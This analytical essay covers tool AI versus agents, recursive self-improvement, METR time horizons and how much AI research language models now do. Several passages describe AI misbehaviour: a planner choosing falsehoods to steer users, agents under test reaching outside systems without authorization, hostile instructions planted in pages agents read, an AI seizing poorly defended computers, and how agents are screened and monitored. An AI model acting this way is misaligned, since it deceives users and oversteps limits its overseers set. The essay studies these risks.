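Some of these questions came up in 2012, before anyone had built a large language model. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised Yudkowsky's institute for assuming that advanced AI would be an agent (*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, 2012). He offered as an alternative model Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver can take it or ask for another.

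Karnofsky argued that tools and agents differ in one step. Both calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given a fixed set of data. A tool then displays the action, its likely effects and some alternatives, while an agent carries the action out. If programmers can separate the calculation from what follows, they can choose to build a tool. Karnofsky argued that a tool might misinterpret a question but would have no drive to act and no reason to trick anyone. He expected advanced AI to work this way by default, because nearly all existing software could work as a tool.

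Karnofsky had sketched his tool as a few lines of code. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Yudkowsky identified four parts of it that nobody knew how to write. The tool would have to work out what the user wants, predict the consequences of actions, find a good plan without checking every possible one, and explain that plan. Even with an explanation, people might be unable to check the plan. If the tool proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, they might have no way to verify that the protein would fold as predicted.

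Requiring explanations that people understand creates another problem, because the program then chooses its words for their effect on a person. If it scores an explanation by whether the user's beliefs turn out to be accurate, it may favour a prediction that comes true because the user believes it, like the forecast that caused the bank run. If it scores only the final outcome, it may favour a falsehood that leads the user to that outcome.

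Yudkowsky also thought that a planner powerful enough to be useful would have to be inventive. People needed about 30 years of mathematics and programming to find a method for solving any Rubik's Cube position in at most 20 moves. A planner that outdid them would have to do original research and write its own software.

Karnofsky was right that the last step can be separated from the rest. The shop's software could show each request to the owner and wait for approval, and many coding agents have such a setting. But he also expected the system's reasoning to be transparent, and a language model's isn't. The model generates a plan token by token without producing a list of options and scores, and the reasoning it writes down may not be what determined the plan.

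The first missing part Yudkowsky identified, an understanding of what users want, came largely from predicting text. He thought it unlikely, though not impossible, that people could build a smarter-than-human planner that didn't improve itself. That question remains open, but language models already write and run new programs while their parameters stay fixed. His main claim, that a useful planner has the dangers of an agent, holds up well in one respect, because the same network can advise or act depending on a small amount of surrounding software. Anyone with a capable adviser therefore already has most of a capable agent. Until someone adds that software, though, a person still has to carry out the advice and can refuse.

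Karnofsky had considered that people might build agents anyway in a race for power. He imagined a programmer who knowingly ignored conventional wisdom about safety, and he recommended security measures to stop such people. In practice, large companies developed agents openly and sold them as ordinary products.

### Economic pressure and the services model

Yudkowsky had pointed out that most software already acts without human approval. A car adjusts its fuel mixture without input from the driver, because getting the driver's advice would be more trouble than it is worth. Gwern built an economic argument on the same observation, using Amdahl's law, which states that the gain from speeding up part of a process is limited by the time the rest takes. If a person's decisions take up half the time, even infinitely fast software can only double the overall speed.

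Requiring human approval for each step slows a task by a larger factor as models get faster. Suppose a task has 100 steps, and a person takes 20 seconds to approve each one. If the model takes 10 seconds per step, the task takes 17 minutes without approval and 50 minutes with it, which is three times as long. If a newer model takes only 1 second per step, the task takes less than 2 minutes without approval and 35 minutes with it, which is 21 times as long.

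The person may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the programs proposed moves and people picked among them. Gwern writes that from around 2007, human errors, including mouse slips, increasingly decided games.

Gwern expected people to prefer agents unless they were considerably worse than tools. Events have fit this prediction well, including its qualification. Users connected GPT-3 to a command line within weeks of getting access in 2020, but neither those experiments nor Auto-GPT worked well enough to replace much human effort. Once agents became more reliable, companies invested heavily in them. If Anyone Builds It attributes this to users wanting agents and agents making business sense. However, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete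 nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's agents still often need close supervision, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct.

*Tools want to become agents* describes a less direct route. If people ask a planning tool for the best way to reach a goal with the resources they have, those resources include the tool itself, so the best plan may be to let it act. This is a reasonable worry about a very capable planner, but language models became agents because developers themselves thought of letting them act.

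Gwern also argued that agents would be more intelligent than tools. A system that can act can choose which data to learn from, run experiments and look things up. It can also refrain from acting, so it should do at least as well as a tool, provided it learns when actions don't help. Language models complicate this argument because they gained most of their general knowledge from a fixed collection of text, without choosing any of it or acting on anything. Reinforcement learning then improved their performance on long tasks, as Gwern would have predicted, but it started from a network that already knew a great deal.

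In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler questioned whether anyone needed a general agent at all. He noted that much of the literature had pictured advanced AI as the mind of a single rational agent, and he proposed "comprehensive AI services" instead. In this model, people get work done by combining many systems that each perform a bounded task, and one of the services is developing new services. Some of the components may be agents, but a translation service, for example, doesn't need lasting goals. Drexler argued that a single agent that could do everything would add danger while offering little that the services lacked.

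Drexler reviewed the report in 2023, after GPT-4 came out. He thought the services model still described the technology well, since people used language models for separate jobs such as translation, summaries and code. But he had expected specialised systems, and one general network was doing all these jobs. He conceded that this undercut, though not decisively, his argument that a general agent would be needlessly complex. General agents now looked easier to build than he had thought, and he expected that people would likely develop them, though he still saw no persuasive case that they would be more valuable.

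Commercial agents fit Drexler's description when they perform a bounded task, such as repairing a checkout program, and then stop. The user's instruction and the list of permitted tools set those bounds. With a different instruction and a longer list, the same model in the same loop can pursue an open-ended goal. These limits are a weaker safeguard than those of a translation system that can only translate.

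### Confinement, reset and read-only information

In their 2012 paper on oracles, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that people could confine an oracle's hardware and easily reset the oracle, and that its background information would be in a detachable read-only module.

A chatbot's hardware can be confined in principle, although a commercial chatbot runs as many copies on many machines. An agent acts on other computers, such as a customer's laptop or a company's servers. Developers therefore rely mainly on lists of permitted actions and on sandboxes, which are software barriers that limit what a program can reach. In 2026, agents under test reached outside systems without authorization. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes these as high-profile hacking incidents.

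Resetting the model is even easier than the paper required. In ordinary use its parameters don't change, so an operator who deletes a session's text gets back exactly the model that started it. But resetting the model does not restore a deleted database or recall a payment. If the agent saves notes for later sessions, the operator has to find and remove those too. The reset model will also be just as likely to make the same mistake, unless someone changes its instructions or trains it further.

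The assumption about information fits worst. A language model's knowledge is spread across the same parameters as its skills, so nobody can detach what it knows about chemistry and leave the rest intact. Developers can detach a document collection that the model searches, but an agent usually has other sources. It reads web pages and emails that anyone might have written, and some of these contain instructions meant to mislead it. It also writes files that it or another agent may read later. Karnofsky's tool worked from a fixed set of data, with at most a few safe, predetermined ways to collect more, whereas an agent's data changes with every pass through the loop, partly because of its own actions.

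### How long a task agents can complete

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures agents by the length of task they can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Researchers first estimate how long each task takes a human expert. They then run the agent on the tasks and fit a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

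Here t is the time a human needs for a task, β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50 per cent time horizon, the task length at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. The 80 per cent horizon is the task length at which the same curve predicts 80 per cent success. With β = 0.7, for example, a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours corresponds to an 80 per cent horizon of about 4 hours. Both horizons are measured in human working time, and the agent may take much less time.

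The horizon has grown from about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to many hours. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) gives an 80 per cent horizon of 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026. METR has warned that its older set of tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Some larger figures are extrapolations, such as the estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours, which he based on an index of general capability.

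The numbers also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) introduced a new set in January, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent. A steady doubling time is also harder to interpret because equal proportional increases in the horizon are not equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AIs hardly increased between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold.

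METR published a further update on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that model capabilities relevant to AI R&D are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Models did less well on tasks that required judgement. They designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

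Results from everyday work at AI companies are lower than the benchmark suggests.

| Tasks | Human time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| METR's benchmark (Claude Mythos Preview) | 4 hours | 80% |
| Work inside Google | About 9 minutes | 80% |
| Work inside OpenAI, with Naam's adjustment | About 16 minutes | 80% |
| Research tasks inside OpenAI, October 2026 | 2–4 hours | 46% |
| Research tasks inside OpenAI, October 2026 | 4–8 hours | 35% |

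Naam calculates that estimates based on the benchmark are 33 times too long for OpenAI's work and 41 times too long for Google's. Part of the gap arises because METR's task lengths reflect generally skilled programmers, and an expert who already knows the project may be up to ten times faster. Benchmarks also favour tasks that a computer can grade, which tend to be tidier than ordinary work.

However, an 80 per cent horizon is a harsh measure of messy work. If one request in four were impossible or too vague to complete, no agent could succeed on 80 per cent of requests, whatever their length. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for such requests, but the size of the correction is uncertain.

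The two sets of OpenAI figures also show that a task's difficulty depends only partly on its length. If agents failed at a constant rate for each minute a task would take a human, 80 per cent success at 16 minutes would imply about 8 per cent at three hours, but the reported rate for tasks of two to four hours is 46 per cent. Success rates also vary widely with the kind of work. TechRadar gives 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the software that runs finished models.

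Agents have improved quickly on the longer tasks. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. An agent that completes a third of such tasks can save a researcher a lot of time if checking the results is much quicker than doing the work.

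## Does language-model development fit the seed-AI scenario?

An agent that fixes training software at an AI company is helping to build the model that will replace it. Some people, including the programmer Willison (2026), already call this recursive self-improvement. He uses the term on his weblog for "when AI systems help train their successors", and by that definition the process has begun. A seed AI in the strict sense, however, has to rewrite itself without human help. The editors of LessWrong's wiki entry on seed AI knew of no example when it was last edited in 2021.

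The scenario combines several claims, and some can be true when others are false.

| Claim | Language-model development so far |
|---|---|
| The program starts small, and its builders understand it | False: the networks have billions of parameters that nobody chose individually |
| It understands its own design | Partly true: a model can explain its training code, but not what most of its parameters do |
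| It edits itself | Mostly false: it edits code and data that people use to train a successor |
| It needs little new hardware | False: companies buy far more computing power for each generation |
| People leave the loop | False so far, although models do part of the research |
| The gain is fast | Fast for a technology, but over years, not weeks or hours |

### How small the seed was meant to be

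In *The Plan to Singularity*, an early work on seed AI, Yudkowsky (1999) expected that coding a mind would be a huge project, too big for any one team with realistic funding. He wanted to share the work among open-source volunteers and a new AI industry, and to run the finished program on rented supercomputers. His target date was 2010, or preferably 2005, because he hoped to finish before anyone could destroy humanity with nanotechnology. After the Singularity Institute opened in July 2000, he added a note that a private research team might manage the job with fewer resources than he had thought.

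Under the plan, the industry's first product was to be an AI that helped programmers find errors and cut the cost of software, and AI companies do now earn much of their money from coding tools. But Yudkowsky rejected the idea that AI needed only "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware", which fairly describes how language models came about. A short training program, a lot of text and many chips produced abilities that he had expected people to design piece by piece. He has since written that he no longer considers the theory in his 2002 chapter useful for building an AI from scratch.

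Language models differ from Yudkowsky's seed AI more in how well their designers understand them than in size. An engineer can read the code that trains a language model without learning how the trained network does arithmetic or picks a rhyme. The designers in Yudkowsky's scenario would have known what each part of the mind was for, and the AI could have used that knowledge to start its own work.

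### What it means for a model to edit itself

Whether a language model can edit itself depends on what counts as its source code. The program that trains it could count. Language models can read, explain and improve such programs, as AlphaEvolve did when it sped up a calculation used in training Gemini. The trained parameters would then resemble a compiled program, the machine-readable version of source code. But compiling usually takes minutes, while training a leading model takes months and costs tens of millions of dollars or more.

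Suppose a model finds a change to the training code that makes the next model 5 per cent better at research. The model that found the change does not itself improve. A company has to train, test and deploy the successor before the improved ability can contribute to the next change. Yudkowsky's seed AI would run the improved code itself and could begin the next improvement at once.

The other candidate is the parameters. An agent with access to a copy of its own parameters could train that copy further, as people do when they fine-tune a model. This would change the model directly, but not through any insight into its own mind. The agent would have to run much the same calculation as ordinary training to work out which of billions of numbers to change and by how much. Some people think AIs could learn to predict the effect of changing parameters, as they learned to predict how proteins fold,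 and could then add new abilities by editing the parameters directly. Nobody has shown that this would take less computation than training.

The most exact version of a seed AI is the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that rewrites its code only after proving that the change is an improvement. Neither kind of editing comes close to this standard, because developers of language models have no such proofs. They try a change, usually on a small model first, and keep it if the results improve.

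In 2002 Yudkowsky also described four stages in an AI's understanding of code. At the first, it again understands code as an optimising compiler does. At the second, it recognises that two differently built pieces of code serve the same purpose, which he said was already beyond the AI of the time. At the third, it can invent a new method and test it against a simple measure of usefulness. At the fourth, it can trace the connection all the way from lines of code to intelligence, and so add something new to its own mind.

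Language models do the second routinely. AlphaEvolve did the third, using a measure its engineers supplied. Nobody, including the people who build language models, has reached the fourth for them, yet the models have improved greatly. This counts against the scenario's assumption that an AI or its builders must understand intelligence before they can increase it. A language model could therefore become very good at improving its successors without understanding itself in the way Yudkowsky had in mind.

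### Hardware and people

A takeoff of weeks or hours leaves no time to build chip factories, so nearly all the gain would have to come from better software on existing machines. Yudkowsky did expect a seed AI to obtain more hardware, but only as an extra. In 2002 he suggested that an impressive result might win its builders funding for a much larger computer, and in the debate with Hanson he mentioned an AI that seizes poorly defended computers on the internet. For language models, by contrast, more hardware has been one of the main causes of progress.

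Hardware also slows the testing of ideas. A seed AI could test a small edit by running the new version. But a change that helps a small language model may do nothing for a large one, and the only sure test is to train the large one. People pay for these expensive tests, so they decide which ones to run. They also decide what the next model should be good at.

Language-model development could come to depend less on human researchers without depending less on hardware. An AI company might one day have no human researchers and still wait months for each training run. The process would be recursive, but its pace would depend on how many chips the company had and how well it used them.

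### The 2008 debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in late 2008 about whether such a process would be local and sudden or spread across an economy. Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool that plans to improve a set of tools useful for making better tools, keep the improvements to itself, and continue until its costs are low enough for it to take over most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working. Tools help improve other tools all the time, he wrote, but the resulting bursts of improvement usually die out quickly, and no more than three in history had changed the growth rate of the world economy.

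Hanson thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents to a thousand professionals, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that visiting the future to see modern software would have helped the team much. He argued that effective tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AI minds would do any better than Engelbart.

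Yudkowsky's answer was recursivity, his term for how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Engelbart's tools did not improve his engineers' minds, but a seed AI would improve its own mind.

Hanson also listed factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest, and several of these factors can be checked against the AI industry.

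| Factor | Expected effect | Language-model companies |
|---|---|---|
| Quality depends on a few crucial choices | One competitor pulls ahead | There have been few such choices, and others could copy the biggest, the transformer network, because Google published it |
| Competitors learn about one another's work | The rest catch up | They learn a lot, from papers, staff who change jobs and the products themselves |
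| Competitors need inputs from each other | The rest share the gains | They rely on a few chip makers, which profit whoever wins |
| Resources are unequal | One competitor pulls ahead | Very unequal: few companies can pay for the largest training runs |
| Earlier wins help with later ones | One competitor pulls ahead | True, through revenue and through models that help with research |
| Output quickly becomes input (Yudkowsky's addition) | One competitor pulls ahead | Increasingly true, but training a new model still takes months |

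So far the industry looks more like what Hanson expected. Several companies have remained close competitors for years, and progress has come from many people making mostly small improvements. The companies also sell their tools, whereas UberTool would have kept its tools to itself. Anyone with a subscription can use a model to write software, including software for a rival model.

Yudkowsky's view fits language models better than Hanson's on how general a single system can be. One network can translate, write programs and answer legal questions without separate teams building each skill. Hanson's view fits better on where the system's knowledge comes from. According to the MIRI researchers Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, he had argued that the power is in the culture. A language model acquires most of its abilities from the writing of a whole civilisation, whereas a seed AI was supposed to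 need much less of that writing.

None of this refutes Yudkowsky's main prediction, which was about what happens after an AI becomes good enough at improving AI. In 2002 he expected programmers to dominate the early stages, so several years of shared and fairly steady progress fit both his view and Hanson's. Such progress would be better evidence against Yudkowsky's view if AIs were already doing most of the research.

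### What the Singularity Institute predicted

Critics of MIRI have asked why it spent so long on recursive self-improvement if AI arrived by another route. In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (2022), Soares and Bensinger reply that the critics misunderstand the history. Around 2008, many people claimed that AI would never exceed humans by much, or that it would do so without changing the pace of economic growth. The futurist Ray Kurzweil expected computer hardware to keep improving at its usual rate even after AIs could help with the research. Recursive self-improvement was an argument against these views. Soares and Bensinger say its important conclusion was that a sufficiently smart AI would rapidly improve until it left humans far behind, not that people should expect a seed AI.

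A reviewer objected that the essay omits the Institute's intention to build a seed AI, which the reviewer considered highly relevant. The reviewer cited the Institute's website from around 2006 and a 2011 public debate in which Yudkowsky jokingly called the Institute the "Institute for Carefully Programmed Intelligence Explosions".

The Institute's own texts support the reviewer. Yudkowsky wrote "We must create a 'seed AI'" in the plan that led to the Institute's founding, and his later note on that plan assigns the job to a private research team. *SIAI's Short-Term Research Program* quotes a 2007 post from the Institute's blog that set out two lines of research. One was to experiment with existing AI systems that modify and improve their own source code, and the other was to develop mathematics for analysing more advanced ones. LessWrong's wiki also lists the Institute among the organisations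 pursuing a seed AI.

Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues write in the white paper *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the Institute aims to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. This is compatible with aiming to build a seed AI, since an organisation that fears a badly made one might try to build a safe one first.

However, Yudkowsky explicitly described his 1999 plan as a way to change the future, not as a projection of it. Soares and Bensinger concede much of the reviewer's point. They write that a seed AI was one of Yudkowsky's top guesses before deep learning took off, and that he probably pictured something small, clean and well understood compared with today's networks. They think this was reasonable in 2003, when neither neural networks nor any other approach worked well. They argue that if progress required understanding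 intelligence, people who gained that understanding could build a simple AI and let it take over. They also accept that MIRI was slow to see how far neural networks might go. In January 2015 Soares gave deep learning a 10 to 40 per cent chance of leading all the way to general AI.

The reviewer is right about the history, but the wider conclusion could still be correct. Soares and Bensinger think events have confirmed it, and their main example is AlphaZero, which surpassed the best human Go players by playing against itself. This is good evidence that a program can keep improving past human level. It is much weaker evidence that a general AI would rise rapidly above that level by improving itself. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can play millions of games and learn from every result, and AlphaZero never changed the learning method its designers had written.

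The seed scenario also requires AI to become good at AI research no later than it becomes good at most other things. Otherwise the economy will already have changed a great deal by the time the feedback begins. AI's coding ability has moved ahead of many of its other skills, but its judgement about which research to pursue has not.

### When feedback speeds up

In 2002 Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to climbing a ladder, where the question is whether the AI can see enough new improvements from each rung to reach the next. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he called this the return on cognitive reinvestment and noted that hardly anyone had tried to formalize Good's idea. A simple model makes the condition for continued self-improvement precise.

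Let A be the ability of AI software on fixed hardware, measured so that twice the ability does twice as much research in a given time. Let E be all the research effort spent so far, and let r be the number of times A doubles when E doubles. Then

$$A \propto E^{r}$$

To double A, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). The next doubling therefore requires 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the last one. If AIs do all the research, they also supply effort twice as fast after each doubling. The time per doubling changes by the ratio of the two:

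$$\frac{T_{n+1}}{T_n} = \frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r - 1}$$

If r is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If r is less than 1, each takes longer, even though AIs do all the work and keep getting better at it. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| r | Time per doubling, relative to the last | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|
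| 0.5 | 2.00 | 512 years | 1,023 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 4.8 years | 25 years |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.25 | 0.87 | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 16 days | 3.3 years |

Recursive self-improvement therefore does not always lead to an explosion. With r = 0.8, the process is fully recursive but slows down. With r = 1.25, it speeds up but takes nearly six years to multiply ability by about a thousand. Only a much higher r, or a much faster first doubling, would shorten this to anything like the weeks or hours that Yudkowsky recommended planning for.

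Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, estimated r at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research organisation Forethought used a central value of about 1.2 for AI software in 2025, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At the bottom of that range, each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the last, and at the top it takes 0.6 times as long. The range is wide partly because human researchers had more computing power every year, which makes it hard to tell how much past progress came from their effort.

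The model also leaves out the time and hardware that experiments need. Suppose a research project takes four weeks of thinking and programming and two weeks of waiting for a training run. AIs that work ten times as fast cut the four weeks to less than three days, but the whole project still takes about two and a half weeks instead of six, a speedup of only two and a half times. Even infinitely fast AIs would make it only three times as fast. With better software, an experiment of a given size needs less computation, so the wait might shrink too, but not if researchers have to test their ideas on ever larger models. The AIs doing the research also run on chips that could otherwise run experiments.

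Another assumption is that AIs can replace people in every part of the research. If they can do only 90 per cent of it, the remaining 10 per cent limits the overall speed, just as the training run does. Also, r cannot stay constant for ever, because software on a fixed set of chips can improve only so much. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) surveys the limits of computation that would restrict any self-improving program. Because of these limits, an explosion would end at some point, though possibly well beyond human ability.

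### Lambert's lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has worked on training language models, expects progress to look more linear than exponential in retrospect. In *Lossy self-improvement*, on his site Interconnects (2026), he accepts that models have become central to AI development and that 2026 will feel like a huge step, but argues that they still don't meet the conditions for recursive self-improvement. Models would have to keep producing better models in a closed loop, each gain would have to lead to a bigger one, and the process would have to continue without friction using up the gains.

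The first source of friction Lambert describes is that the kind of research AIs can automate is too narrow. AIs do best when they have a single number to improve. An agent can try hundreds of changes overnight to lower a model's log loss, but a lower loss does not always make a model more useful. Training a leading model involves many goals at once. Lambert estimates that more than 90 per cent of the challenge in the later stages of training is getting the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, especially without damaging the model's other abilities. He remembers similar excitement during his doctorate about software that would design neural networks automatically, but that software never changed his job.

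Reed (2026) also denies, in *The Goodhart Singularity*, that automating AI research is enough for superintelligence. The title alludes to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. A loop that improved scores on AI research tasks might speed up sharply without producing a system better at everything else.

Lambert thinks the biggest problem is that adding more agents brings diminishing returns. A researcher gains a lot from running three or four at a time, and some people can make good use of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 worthwhile tasks a day. Copies of one model tend to have the same ideas, so the intuition of the best few researchers and the time needed to run experiments remain the bottleneck. A smaller obstacle is money, because company leaders decide which projects get the chips, and Lambert thinks they are unlikely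 to give billions of dollars' worth of computing power to AIs working alone.

In the comments on Interconnects, one reader asked whether this friction is permanent or will lessen as models get better at dividing up research. Another suggested that much research could be turned into tasks that are easy to check, and that companies could use huge numbers of agents on them. Replying to a related comment, Lambert said that models are still "quite awful" at devising useful training data, and that ideas for such data are very hard to find.

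A believer in rapid takeoff had already made a stronger reply to an earlier Lambert essay, arguing that these bottlenecks come from the people in the process. If an AI is better than the best human researchers at the whole job, including choosing what to try, nobody has to think of 300 tasks for it. People went from the first successful deep image classifiers to GPT-4 in about ten years, and going from an AI that can do all the programming to one that can do all the research looks like a smaller step. The believer guessed that people without AI help would need 3 to 10 years to take that step, not 30. Developers could also train research judgement directly, by rewarding a model when its ideas improve small experiments or when it correctly forecasts the results of training runs.

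The same reply applies to the point about money. The cost of running a model at a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of 9 to 40 a year, depending on the task. Even at the lower rate, if AIs doing research put a company six months ahead, it could run its models at a third of the cost. A company that would otherwise have spent $10 billion a year on running its models would save more than $6 billion a year for as long as the lead lasted, which would give it a strong financial reason to allocate chips to those AIs.

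This reply works only if AIs can learn the judgement that Lambert thinks they lack. He describes a stage that Yudkowsky also described in 2002, in which an AI finds many minor improvements to itself but only its programmers make improvements that open up new possibilities. In Yudkowsky's next stage, the AI sometimes makes such improvements too. Lambert expects models to remain in the earlier stage for a few years, because he has seen nothing to suggest that they will discover the next major method. Small experiments with clear scores may teach a model to refine known methods without teaching it to find a new one. The feedback model cannot show whether AIs will learn to find new methods, because it assumes that they already do all the research.

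Taken literally, Lambert's forecast is more pessimistic than it sounds. In the feedback model, ability grows linearly only when r is 0.5, so that each doubling takes twice as long as the last. When r is 0.8, ability grows roughly as the fourth power of time, which is slower than exponential but much faster than linear. However, Lambert did not specify a scale, and a steady yearly rise in benchmark points can reflect exponential growth in the amount of work a model can do.

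## How much AI research language models do, and whether it speeds progress

Anyone who wants to test Lambert's view, that models make only minor improvements to their successors, needs to know what happens inside AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on this in 2026. The figures are easy to confuse, because they measure different quantities:

- The share of code is the fraction of a company's new code that a model wrote.
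- The share of research tasks led is the fraction of the work in which a model does most of a task and a person supervises.
- The speed-up on one task is how much faster a particular job goes when a model does it.
- The speed-up of overall progress is how much faster new models improve than they would if nobody used AI to develop them.

A company could report a high value for any of the first three while overall progress hardly changed.

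### From part of the work to the whole

Amdahl's law, which Gwern used to explain why people would prefer agents to tools, shows how this can happen. If a model speeds up a fraction f of the work by a factor of k and the rest stays the same, the whole speeds up by

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k}$$

If a model makes 80 days of work in a hypothetical 100-day project ten times faster, those 80 days shrink to 8 and the other 20 stay the same. The project then takes 28 days, so it goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the 80 days shrank to nothing, the other 20 would keep the project from going more than five times as fast.

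The fraction f is the share of researchers' time that the model's tasks used to take, which can differ greatly from the share of code the model writes. If researchers spend 30 per cent of their time writing code, and a model writes 80 per cent of that code ten times as fast, then f is only 24 per cent and the whole project goes 1.3 times as fast. The inputs in this table are also hypothetical.

| Share of the original time that the model affects | Overall speed-up if that part goes 4 times as fast | If it goes 10 times as fast | If it takes no time |
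|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 3.5 | 6.9 | 20 |

The formula assumes that people keep doing the same work in the same proportions, so it leaves out the benefit of any change in what they do. In practice, when code becomes easier to produce, researchers write more of it and try more things, some of which work.

### Most of the code

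Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, reports that by the company's own count, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged in May, meaning code added to the version the company uses. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. Other programs generated some of the remaining code automatically, so people typed less than 20 per cent by hand.

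The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, not quality. The share of code Claude writes is also a poor measure of time saved. Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines a day and now merges 800, of which Claude wrote 640. Claude's share is 80 per cent, but the engineer could still be writing 160 lines a day, more than before.

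Human review of the extra code became a new bottleneck at Anthropic, as Amdahl's law would predict. The company now has Claude check proposed changes for defects before they are merged.

Some of the extra work would never have happened without AI. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But if the company would never have assigned an engineer to it for that long, the fixes were probably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

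Staff reported large gains even on projects they would have worked on anyway. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. In May, METR (2026) criticised a different staff survey that Anthropic had used in a February risk report. It considered the results weak evidence because of the sample size, how the questions were framed, and its own research showing that calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. That last problem probably affects the March poll too.

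### What "leads" means

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the Epoch AI scale it uses. AL0, the lowest level, means no AI involvement. At AL3, an AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, it finds a problem, decides what to do about it, and develops, tests and deploys a solution without human involvement.

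Claude reached AL4 for 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It collaborated or led in more than 90 per cent of the work, and did not reach AL5 in any area Anthropic measured. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, gives 1 per cent for March, so nearly all of the rise came in the five months to August.

An AI at AL4 receives its task from someone else, whereas a person said to lead a research project usually chooses its question. Anthropic also did the rating itself, using Slack messages and other internal records.

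People supervise the agents mostly indirectly. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, too many for people to follow step by step. Software screens each action before an agent carries it out, and according to Mint, a separate monitoring system passes about 50 high-priority cases a week to people.

The index doesn't measure how much time is saved in the roughly 64 per cent of the work in which Claude collaborates without leading, and the overall speed-up depends heavily on that. Amdahl's law shows how much, if the percentages are treated as shares of working time and the 26 per cent is assumed to take no time at all now. The whole would go 1.35 times as fast if collaboration saved no time, 1.6 times as fast if it made its part of the work 1.2 times as fast, and 2.4 times as fast if it made that part twice as fast.

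### Tasks with a fixed score

Anthropic gives each new model the same test. The model receives a program that trains a small AI and has to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the program 4 times as fast.

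The figure of 52 applies to the program that Claude produced, not to the pace of research at Anthropic. Anthropic also warns against treating it as a speed-up for real training runs, because the result depends heavily on how much the starting program could be improved. The comparison between models is more informative and shows very rapid progress on this kind of task.

Agents also closed 97 per cent of a performance gap on an open, numerically scored problem in AI safety, compared with 23 per cent for two researchers who worked on it for about a week. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

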